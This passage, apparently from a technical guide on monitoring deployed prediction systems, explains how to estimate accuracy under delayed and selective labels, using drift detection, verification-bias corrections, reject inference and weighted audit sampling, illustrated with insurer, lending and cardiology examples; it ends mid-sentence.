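Sethi and colleagues trained the fraud model on two months of data and the meta-model on the third, then tested both on the following six months. On card transactions, 66% of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. For the best method based on the fraud model's own confidence, the figures were 51% and 48%. PRODEM raised its first alert in the fourth test month on both data sets, and the other methods raised theirs in the fifth or sixth.

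PRODEM estimated totals better than it predicted single cases. Those rates imply about 970 predicted errors for every 1,000 real ones. About 330 of those predictions are mistaken, but the total is close because false alarms nearly balance missed errors. False positives on card transactions rose by 201% over the test, and PRODEM estimated a rise of 170%. Its estimates were worse for the share of fraud, by value, that the model caught. On card transactions this share fell by 55.6%, while PRODEM estimated a fall of 34.1%. On the account data it fell by 32.4%, while PRODEM estimated a fall of 51.3%.

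The test was also easier than real use in two ways. Fraud labels take one to six months to arrive, but Sethi and colleagues left no gap between training the meta-model and testing it. With a six-month delay, the third month's labels would not be complete until the test was over. Their formula for the share of fraud caught also divides by the actual amount of fraud, which nobody knows during the blind period. Their estimate of false positives does not have this problem.

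### Confidence in language models

A language model that outputs only a team name or an urgency level provides no confidence score to average. An operator can ask the model to state a percentage, use the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or run the case many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Any of these numbers may differ from the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model can send a ticket to the same wrong team in 20 runs out of 20.

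The operator can check the model's stated confidence against old cases whose correct answers are known. Suppose a help desk's model states 90% confidence for 1,000 old tickets, and 780 of them went to the right team. The stated confidence overstates accuracy by 12 percentage points, so when the help desk estimates accuracy on new tickets, it should count each ticket with 90% confidence as 0.78 correct instead of 0.90.

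For this correction to work, the model's stated confidence must also be lower for tickets it is more likely to get wrong. If the model outputs 90% confidence for nearly every ticket, each of those tickets counts as 0.78. That value is perfectly calibrated on the old tickets but useless for monitoring, because the estimated accuracy stays at about 78% however hard the new tickets are.

There is reason to check each urgency level separately in triage. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier were far more accurate on emergencies than at one intermediate level, so their stated confidence would have to differ by as much to be calibrated for both. During the blind period, the operator knows only the level the model assigned, so cases have to be grouped by that level. The results for MOVAL and PRODEM do not settle how well this would work, because they concern image models and a fraud model built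 from decision trees.

### Why a changed rule leaves every estimate the same

Suppose the trouble with the faulty code began when a coverage rule changed. Until last month, the insurer paid for the procedure only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the system denied 120 requests a week, 12 of them wrongly. The insurer then dropped the physiotherapy requirement, but nobody updated the system. Doctors still send the same kinds of request, and the system still gives them the same scores and denies 120 a week, but 90 of those denials are now wrong.

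PSI is zero because neither the requests nor the scores have changed. A second model trained on old decisions disagrees with the system as often as before. The system is still 90% confident in each denial, so the confidence-based estimate remains 12 wrongful denials. The thresholded estimate and the meta-model's predictions don't change either.

No method of this kind could detect that the rule had changed. Each one calculates its estimate from the new inputs, the models' outputs for those inputs, and old labelled cases. All of these are identical whether or not the rule changed, so the method must give the same estimate in both situations. The true number is 12 in one and 90 in the other, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 39 in one of them.

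Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new cases can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine how the correct answers now depend on the inputs. The insurer in this example could avoid the problem by checking the system against a record of its own rule changes, because that record contains information about the correct answers. A bank rarely has such a record when fraudsters change their tactics.

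Even when the inputs do change, they may not show what happened to accuracy. Imagine an emergency department that gives priority only to patients with a high fever. Of 1,000 patients in a normal week, 200 are urgent, and 100 have a high fever, including 60 of the urgent ones. One week, 150 of 1,000 patients have a high fever. There are two possible explanations:

- More feverish patients came, but they are as likely to be urgent as before. Then 90 of the 150 are urgent, and the department leaves about 132 urgent patients without priority.
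- Urgent illness became more common, while urgent and non-urgent patients are each as likely to have a fever as before. Then 400 patients are urgent, 120 of them have a fever, and the department leaves 280 without priority.

The fever count is the same under both assumptions. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is correct under one will be wrong under the other, so the department has to know which kind of change it faces before choosing a method.

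### Testing monitors on changed answers

Solozobov's experiment with card transactions shows this limit in practice. The data covered 182 days, split into a reference month and five later months. The monitoring combined changes in scores, changes in 52 inputs, the model's uncertainty, and the age and completeness of the labels into one score.

| Added change | Months in which monitoring detected it |
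|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and changed labels | 5 of 5 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. This did not change the monitoring signals. The perfect result for the mixed case came from the noise. In the first month, the combined score was 0.655 with noise and changed labels, and 0.653 with noise alone.

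The perfect detection rates also depend on a comparison that no operator can make. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same month without the change, but a real operator would see only one score. Even with no added drift, that score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five months, largely because the labels became older and less complete. The noise was so strong, however, that a simple check of the inputs would have caught it. PSI for the inputs was between 12.9 and 15.1, far above the alert level of 0.25.

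Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scored how well the available evidence supported decisions about the system. By day 60, the score had fallen to 0.418 without drift and 0.242 with concept drift. These figures result from rates of decline built into the simulation, so they do not measure how quickly a real system loses accuracy.

Labels can reveal a change in the correct answers, but only once the labels arrive. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) trained a model on a survey of technology workers to predict whether someone had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then simulated new respondents and gradually weakened the link between symptoms that interfered with work and seeking treatment. Over 20 steps, the model's precision fell from 78.3% to 68.8%, even though the distribution of inputs stayed the same.

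One monitor tracked the largest change in any of 22 inputs and raised an alert at 14 of the 21 points measured. All 14 were false alarms caused by sampling noise, since the simulation had not altered the inputs. Another monitor checked whether the inputs still varied together in the usual way and never raised an alert.

Lafrance and colleagues also tested a detector that used labels and raised an alert when precision fell by more than five percentage points. Each step represented about 1.7 days.

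| Label delay | First alert |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 |
| One week | Step 10 |
| One month | None within 20 steps |
| One year | None within 20 steps |

The detector missed the drop in the last two cases only because the simulation ended too soon. A month's delay is 18 steps, so the drop at step 6 would have become visible at step 24, about six weeks after the drift began. With a year's delay, it would have become visible at step 225.

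## Selective labels: outcomes that the decision itself hides

The methods described so far rely on labels that eventually arrive, or on old cases that already have them. When labels are selective, some never arrive, and the decision affects which ones do. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) define the problem formally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. In slightly adapted notation, Y is the true answer for a case, D is the decision, and X is the recorded information. U is anything relevant that people knew but did not record, such as how ill a patient looked. S is 1 if the answer becomes known and 0 if it doesn't. In lending, approval reveals the answer, so S is 1 whenever D is an approval. In other settings, a later step such as an appeal or a medical test reveals the answer,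 and D affects whether that step happens.

The operator wants to know P(Y|X), the probability of each answer among all cases with the same recorded information. Its labels show only P(Y|X, S = 1), the probability among those cases whose answers became known. Chen and colleagues point out that the two can differ even with an unlimited number of cases.

Waiting does not help either. Suppose that patients at the invented insurer successfully contest 160 of the 200 wrongful denials each week and never contest the other 40. The count of known errors in each weekly cohort then levels off at 160. The insurer would treat 160 as the complete total when calculating its maturity curve, so it would correct each new cohort's count to 160, which accounts for the delay but still omits the 40 uncontested errors.

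*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, the answer exists for every case but stays hidden. For example, a qualified reviewer can still determine whether a denied scan met the coverage rules. In the second, no answer exists. Someone who is denied a loan can neither repay it nor default, so a reviewer can only estimate what would have happened.

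### Worst-case bounds

An operator can still work out which error rates are possible. Of the invented insurer's 2,000 denials in one week, patients appeal 200, and the insurer reverses 160. Assume that all the appeal decisions are right. Let Y = 1 mean that a denial was wrongful. Then:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1, S = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 0)

The first term is 160 / 2,000, or 8%. The second could be anything from zero to 90%, because 90% of denials were not appealed.

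- If all 1,800 uncontested denials were right, 160 of 2,000 denials were wrong, or 8%.
- If all 1,800 were wrong, 1,960 of 2,000 denials were wrong, or 98%.

The true rate, 10%, is close to the lower bound, but the insurer can't learn this from the appeal data. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of cases without a label, so another year of appeals at the same rate would leave it at 90 percentage points. The range for the system's overall error rate is even wider, from 1.6% to 99.6%, because none of the 8,000 approvals leads to an appeal.

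Assumptions can narrow the range. If uncontested denials are wrong no more often than contested ones, at most 80% of all denials were wrong. If the insurer has good reason to think between 1% and 20% of uncontested denials are wrong, the range for all denials shrinks to between 8.9% and 26%. That reason has to come from outside the appeal data, such as from a review of randomly chosen denials. A later section applies these bounds to real insurance appeals.

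### Why reweighting on recorded features fails

Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues corrected for late claims by weighting each known claim by the inverse of its probability of being known. The same approach can produce badly wrong estimates with selective labels. Suppose the 2,000 denied requests all look alike in the insurer's records, and one in ten leads to an appeal. Each appeal then counts as ten denials, so the 160 reversals become an estimate of 1,600 wrongful denials.

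That is eight times the true number. Doctors knew things about their patients that the insurer had not recorded, and they contested 80% of the wrongful denials but only about 2% of the correct ones. Dividing 160 by 0.80 would give the right total of 200. But to calculate that 80%, the insurer would need to know how many denials were wrongful, which is the number it is trying to find.

Weighting requires two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case receives a label must not depend on its true answer, a condition called missing at random. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label, which is called overlap or positivity. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the second condition often fails even when the records are complete. In New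 Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release no such defendants, there are no outcomes from these cases to weight.

### Correcting for who gets tested

In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first result looks worrying, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not typical of all those who had the first test.

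Imagine a model that flags 200 of 1,000 patients as possibly ill. Doctors test 180 of the flagged patients and 80 of the others.

| | Patients | Tested | Ill among those tested | Estimated ill in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 180 | 90 (50%) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 98 | 180 |

Among tested patients, the model flagged 90 of the 98 who were ill, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) appears to be 92%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that calculates the illness rate among tested patients separately for the flagged and unflagged groups, then applies each rate to everyone in that group. That gives 100 ill patients among the flagged and 80 among the unflagged, for a sensitivity of 100 / 180, or 56%. Specificity rises from 72 / 162, or 44%, to 720 / 820, or 88%.

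The correction assumes that, among patients with the same flag, doctors' choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is ill. If doctors tested the unflagged patients who looked sickest, the other 720 would be healthier than the correction assumes. If only 2% of those 720 were ill, sensitivity would be about 82%. Without any assumption about the untested patients, sensitivity could be anywhere from 11% to 93%.

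Correcting for selective labels can change accuracy estimates substantially. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed specificity.

Chance also has a large effect, because the estimate depends on a few missed cases. If 5 of the 80 unflagged patients had been ill instead of 8, corrected sensitivity would have been 67%. With 11, it would have been 48%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

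Cronin and Vickers also ran simulations using the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The true AUROC in the simulation was 0.750. When doctors tested 10% of 5,000 patients, the corrected estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860.

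### A heart-attack model that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective testing can also reverse what a model learns. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Some forms are clearly visible on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one. Doctors can confirm a diagnosis by cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that only some patients undergo.

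Doctors usually catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only when something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. The model is not given this information. Patients with normal ECGs in its training data often have disease that an ECG cannot detect, so the model learns to associate normal ECGs with high risk, even though a normal ECG is usually a good sign in untested patients.

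Schubert and colleagues derive this effect from Bayes' rule. For patients with a given ECG, let a be the probability of being tested if they have undetectable disease, and b the probability if they don't. Compared with the odds among all patients with that ECG, the odds of undetectable disease are a/b times as high among tested patients and (1 − a)/(1 − b) times as high among untested ones. When a is larger than b, the odds are therefore higher among tested patients and lower among untested ones.

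In their simulation, 90% of patients with undetectable disease have a warning sign that the ECG does not show, compared with 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal. When undetectable disease makes up 70% of all disease, these settings imply the following risks:

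| | Risk of disease if tested | Risk of disease if untested |
|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal ECG | 56% | 56% |

A model that estimated the risks of tested patients perfectly would therefore rank untested patients in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and undetectable disease.

Reweighting on the ECG left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378 in a version of the simulation with sampled patients. Weights that also used the hidden warning sign raised it to 0.638, but a real hospital would rarely have all of that information. Training the model only on detectable disease also gave 0.638. This approach requires labels that separate the two kinds of disease, but it doesn't require knowing why doctors tested each patient.

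Schubert and colleagues then looked for the pattern in two groups of real patients. The first came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital, and included 2,437 visits in which doctors catheterised the patient within ten days and 65,854 in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The second was 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries.

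They trained three ECG models on the catheterised emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Untested patients have no such label, so for them the outcome was whether they had a major adverse cardiovascular event (MACE) within 30 days. They also trained models in Chongqing on individual forms of the disease and tested those models on the emergency patients. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

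| Model or training target | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | MACE, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |
| Chongqing: any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Chongqing: blocked artery (OMI) | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Chongqing: heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Chongqing: heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
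| Chongqing: unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

All three models in the first rows did well among catheterised patients but worse than chance among untested ones. A hospital that tested them only on catheterised patients would have missed this failure. The best models for untested patients were among the weaker ones for catheterised patients. Models trained on blocked arteries or heart attacks still ranked untested patients usefully, but training on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reversed the ranking. Among the tenth of untested patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had MACE, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

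MACE is an imperfect proxy for missed disease, because some patients with missed acute coronary syndrome have no such event and some events have other causes. The three models were tested on a different outcome as well as different patients, so the drop in their AUROC cannot be due entirely to selection. Schubert and colleagues also tested the Chongqing models for MACE among catheterised patients, which helps to separate the two changes. The unstable-angina model had an AUROC of 0.402 in that group, so its ranking was already reversed among tested patients. Its AUROC was lower still among untested patients, at 0.310. The same pattern appeared when Schubert and colleagues used death within 30 days as the outcome, with AUROCs of 0.387 to 0.442 for the three models. The pattern is therefore less likely to be an artefact of how MACE was defined, although deaths also have many causes.

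### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

No remedy recovers the missing answers without an assumption or some new labels.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | A test of software against stricter reviewers | Similar cases for each reviewer, and reviewers who differ in leniency |
| Reject inference | Estimated answers for rejected cases | Rejected cases that resemble accepted ones, or differ in a known way |
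| Expert consistency | Labels where experts nearly always agree | Agreement that reflects the right answer |
| Partial identification | A range of possible results | Few assumptions, but the range may be wide |
| Random exceptions | Real answers for some cases of every kind | Willingness to accept the cost of the exceptions |

Contraction, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 bail cases and releases 900 defendants, 180 of whom miss their court date. A strict judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 500, of whom 50 miss court. To test software that would release 500 defendants, a researcher starts with the 900 whom the lenient judge released, removes the 400 whom the software rates riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 500 missed court. If 40 did, the software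 appears to do better than the strict judge.

The method cannot test software more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also ignores the 100 defendants whom that judge kept in jail, some of whom the software might have released. The judges' cases must be comparable, which usually means that a court assigns them at random. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to related methods, adds that the choice of decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. For example, the comparison is unfair if one judge also sends defendants reminders about their court dates.

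Chen and colleagues use the same differences to narrow worst-case bounds. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 18% and 28% of the 1,000 defendants would have missed court. For the strict judge, the range is 5% to 55%. With random assignment, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18% and 28%.

There is also a formula for an exact figure. For two judges, it divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in release rates:

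(18% − 5%) / (90% − 50%) = 32.5%

This is outside the possible range. The formula assumes that defendants on whom the judges disagree are as risky as defendants in general. Here they must be riskier, perhaps because both judges release the safest defendants. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong for many real settings. They tested the exact formula and the bounds on 10,459 home loan applications with simulated loan officers. Models trained using the bounds were more accurate, even when the formula's assumption held.

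A fully automated insurer cannot use these methods, because its software applies the same threshold to every request. The insurer would need records of similar requests handled by human reviewers, some stricter than others.

### Filling in the missing answers

Lenders often estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, contrast it with the "known good-bad" approach, which uses only accepted applicants and treats them as representative of all applicants. A simple form of reject inference trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to label the rejected ones, so any errors in those labels become part of the training data. Another form, parcelling, assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same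 score. The lender has to choose how much riskier and has no data to check that choice.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had a rare opportunity to test such methods in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

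Rejection alone cannot explain a gap that large. Monedo had rejected 18,047 other applications. Even if every one of them had become a bad loan, the bad rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other way, such as its timing.

Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve lending models and is more useful for evaluating them. Their method repeatedly assigns possible outcomes to rejected applicants, using prior estimates of risk, and measures the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. Its estimates of the AUROC had a typical error of 0.011, compared with 0.123 when the lender ignored rejected applicants and 0.128 when it reweighted accepted ones. In simulations, the method was less accurate when the prior estimates were poor, but still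 more accurate than ignoring rejected applicants.

Another way to fill the gaps is to trust experts' decisions where they are highly consistent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, which the data recorded only for investigated calls. If a model estimated that staff would investigate a call less than 5% of the time, the researchers labelled the case as not leading to removal. This changed little in the real data, because few calls fell below that threshold, but it made a large difference in a partly artificial version with many such calls.

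The weakness is that experts can all be wrong in the same way. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), that agreement may come from shared bias and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. If the invented insurer's reviewers had all applied an outdated rule to the faulty procedure code, this method would label the wrongful denials as correct.

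Operators can also ask experts to assess each unlabelled case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 unresponsive patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal problem had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery had treatment continued.

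Two models had almost the same AUROC among patients with known outcomes, 0.882 and 0.884. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, the first model's estimated chances of recovery differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5. But the second model had been trained to match the experts, and its probabilities were much less accurate than the first's for patients with known outcomes. The experts' estimates may also be too pessimistic, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a model is right.

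### Results that hold whatever the missing answers are

Worst-case bounds may show which of two systems is better even when they are too wide to give a useful error rate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine whether an existing algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without becoming less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of each decision are. They make no assumptions about why labels are missing.

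Sometimes the available data are enough to show that the existing algorithm does not offer the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For such cases, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing answers turn out to be. A regulator could then justify a change without knowing either system's exact error rate. Obtaining exact figures requires assuming that labels are missing at random and that every kind of case has a chance of receiving one.

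They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes can overstate how well a system performs.

### Random exceptions to the decision

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by making exceptions at random. If a lender approves a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, each of those loans can be weighted to represent 50 such applicants. Unrecorded information cannot distort the weights because the lender set the probability itself.

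*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this remedy for AI systems in which a fast component chooses which actions a slower one carries out. If the fast component wrongly gives an action a low score, the system never tries it and so never corrects the score. The paper proposes guaranteeing each action a minimum chance of selection. Adding randomness to the choice is not enough if a fixed threshold still excludes every low-scoring action.

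Exceptions have costs, as Monedo's random loans show. In emergency care, a hospital cannot ethically make urgent patients wait to see what happens, but it could order an extra test for a few randomly chosen patients whom its software rates as low risk. An insurer has an easier task, because reviewers can re-examine randomly chosen approvals and denials without first changing them. The next section explains how to design such reviews.

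### How retraining entrenches an error

Selective labels do more damage when an operator uses them to retrain the system. Suppose the invented insurer records a denial as correct unless somebody overturns it. Under the faulty procedure code, 90 of 120 weekly denials are wrongful, but patients get only 50 of them overturned. The other 40 enter the training data labeled as correct, along with the 30 correct denials.

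If the 120 requests look alike to the system, it learns that 70 of them (58%) broke the rules, when only 30 (25%) did. With a denial threshold of 50%, the retrained system will keep denying these requests, whereas one trained on the right answers would approve them. Each week of denials adds more records with the same error. If doctors give up appealing, the recorded share of correct denials rises, and so does the system's estimate of the probability that such requests break the rules.

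Leaving unlabelled cases out of the training data does not solve the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In lending terms, suppose 90% of applicants are renters, 10% are homeowners, and all would repay. The model has one adjustable weight, θ, which cannot be negative. A homeowner's score is θ, a renter's is −θ, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more.

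With complete data, retraining would set θ to zero and everyone would get a loan. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only homeowners. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum and renters' scores fall further. The lender's records show a perfect repayment rate while it rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the retrained model can end up as far from the right one as its permitted settings allow, even when the applicants never change.

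Valdrighi and colleagues keep rejected applicants in the training data and assign each one a range of possible repayment probabilities. The model then trains on real outcomes for accepted applicants and on a near-worst-case loss for the others. In simulated lending, this performed almost as well as training with every label. They prove that the model stays within a certain distance of the one complete data would produce if the true probabilities lie within the assumed ranges. That distance grows with the share of rejected applicants and the width of the ranges, so a lender that knows almost nothing about the people it rejects gets only a weak guarantee.

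## Checking a random sample of decisions

An audit sample is a set of cases that the operator draws with known probabilities and gives to qualified reviewers to decide again. Appeals cannot replace it, because they depend on which patients know how to object and have the energy to do so. No appeal will expose any of the invented insurer's 160 weekly wrongful approvals, but reviewers who reread a random sample of approvals will find about two wrongful ones in every hundred. They can also finish within days or weeks, while an appeal may take 30 weeks. Because reviewers apply the current coverage rules, they can notice when a rule has changed and the system has not, which no method based on inputs and scores can do.

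The US unemployment insurance system has audited both payments and denials since 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Every week, each state randomly selects some of its payments and some of its denials, and investigators reconstruct those claims using information they have verified. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the yearly sample at 360 payments in the ten smallest states and 480 elsewhere, plus 150 denials of each of three types.

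These samples are small, but they have exposed a systematic error. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 11.26% of monetary denials, which concern a worker's past earnings, were improper in 2023. When the state had recalculated the worker's earnings without considering the alternative earnings period that many states allow, 56% of denials were improper. These cases made up 7% of monetary denials but about 36% of the improper ones. O'Rourke suggests that recalculated cases may be inherently harder, but where the state did consider another period, only 12% of denials were improper. Later sections describe similar audits of Medicare Advantage denials and of Medicare's contractors.

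### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Suppose the invented insurer reviews 100 of its 2,000 denials and 100 of its 8,000 approvals from one week, and finds 10 wrongful denials and 2 wrongful approvals. The error rate in the sample is 6%, well above the true 3.6%, because denials make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all decisions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, corrects for this by dividing each error by its case's probability of selection:

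estimated errors = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers the reviewed cases. yᵢ is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the probability that the insurer selects it for review. Here πᵢ is 100/2,000 = 0.05 for a denial and 100/8,000 = 0.0125 for an approval. The estimate is therefore 10/0.05 + 2/0.0125 = 200 + 160 = 360 errors, or 3.6%.

The estimate is right on average because a wrong decision enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then counts as 1/πᵢ errors, so its expected contribution is one. This holds regardless of why errors happen or who complains about them.

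Any single sample can still be misleading. With 10 errors in 100 sampled denials, the 95% interval for the share of wrongful denials is roughly 5% to 18%, or about 100 to 350 a week. That range is wide, but appeals alone gave a much wider one, from 8% to 98%. Combining the two sources narrows it to 8% to 18%, because the 160 successful appeals rule out a share below 8%.

Once all the appeals are in, the insurer can get a better estimate by drawing its 100 reviews from the 1,800 denials that nobody contested. Reviewers would find about 2 errors, which gives a 95% range of 4 to 127 errors in that group. Adding the 160 known errors gives a total of 164 to 287, or 8% to 14% of all denials.

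Selection probabilities can also differ unintentionally. The unemployment audit samples weekly payments, so someone who collects benefits for 20 weeks is about 20 times as likely to be selected as someone who collects them for one. The U.S. Department of Labor notes that this can bias estimates about claimants unless analysts weight for it.

### Dividing the reviews between approvals and denials

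If the insurer drew 200 cases at random from all its decisions, only about 40 would be denials. Reviewers would find about four of those wrongful, and the 95% interval for the share of denials that are wrongful would run from 3% to 24%. The insurer can avoid such a wide interval by stratifying, which means deciding in advance how many cases to draw from each branch.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total number of errors. It makes the number of reviews in each branch proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of decisions in the branch and p is their error rate. For denials this is 2,000 × 0.30 = 600, and for approvals 8,000 × 0.14 = 1,120. So about 70 of 200 reviews go to denials and 130 to approvals.

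The table gives the approximate standard error of each weekly count.

| Denials reviewed | Approvals reviewed | Wrongful denials (true: 200) | Wrongful approvals (true: 160) | All errors (true: 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (proportional) | 160 | 95 | 89 | 130 |
| 70 (Neyman) | 130 | 72 | 98 | 122 |
| 100 (equal) | 100 | 60 | 112 | 127 |
| 180 | 20 | 45 | 250 | 254 |

For estimating the total, Neyman allocation is only slightly better than a proportional or equal split, but much better than reviewing 180 denials and 20 approvals. It also treats every error as equally important. An auditor may reasonably disagree, since a wrongful approval costs the insurer money while a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment. If the auditor considers one wrongful denial as bad as five wrongful approvals, the 600 for denials becomes 3,000, and the best split is about 146 denials and 54 approvals.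 An auditor who cares only about wrongful denials would review only denials, but nobody would notice if the system began approving requests it should refuse.

The formula also requires error rates that the insurer does not yet know, so the insurer can start with equal numbers and adjust the split after the first audit.

### When a sample contains few errors or none

If reviewers check n random cases and find no errors, the true error rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

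A sample of 100 approvals with no errors is compatible with an error rate of 3%, or 240 wrongful approvals a week. At the true rate of 2%, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 low-priority patients was really urgent, an emergency department would have to re-rate about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when a sample contains very few errors. A specimen report in the U.S. Department of Labor's letter gives an improper denial rate of 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 percentage points, from 131 cases, so the interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. That rate corresponds to about one error. An exact calculation for one error in 131 cases gives a range from nearly zero to about 4.2%.

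Sampling more heavily where errors are likely helps, but only to a limited extent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested software that scans records of AI agents' work for rule violations. The plan was to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, because a plain random sample would have contained few violations. Reaching the target of 100 confirmed violations was still difficult, and the estimates of how many violations the software caught had wide intervals.

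### Reviewing the cases the model is unsure about

Operators often send reviewers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. This is a good way to find individual errors, but it can badly distort the estimated error rate.

Suppose the insurer's system issues 2,000 denials. It has low confidence in 400, of which 80 are wrongful, and high confidence in 1,600, of which 120 are wrongful. If reviewers check only the low-confidence denials, they will find that 20% are wrongful, twice the rate for all denials. They will learn nothing about the other 120 errors, and weighting the sample can't correct for this because those cases had no chance of being selected. If the system has high confidence in its wrongful denials involving the faulty procedure code, the audit will never include them.

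Now suppose the insurer reviews 60 low-confidence and 40 high-confidence denials, and finds 12 and 3 errors. The raw error rate is 15%. The selection probabilities are 60/400 = 0.15 and 40/1,600 = 0.025, so the weighted estimate is 12/0.15 + 3/0.025 = 200 errors, or 10%, which is correct. The insurer can calculate this only if it recorded the probabilities when it drew the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that when AI outputs are grouped by confidence for an audit, random sampling and weighting within the groups make the estimate valid, even if the confidence scores are unreliable.

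Good scores matter for precision. In this example, the standard error is about 70 errors, compared with 60 for a plain random sample of 100 denials. Targeting made the estimate less precise because each error found among the high-confidence denials counts as 40, and the sample contains only a few such errors.

One safeguard is to mix targeted and uniform sampling. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses this formula:

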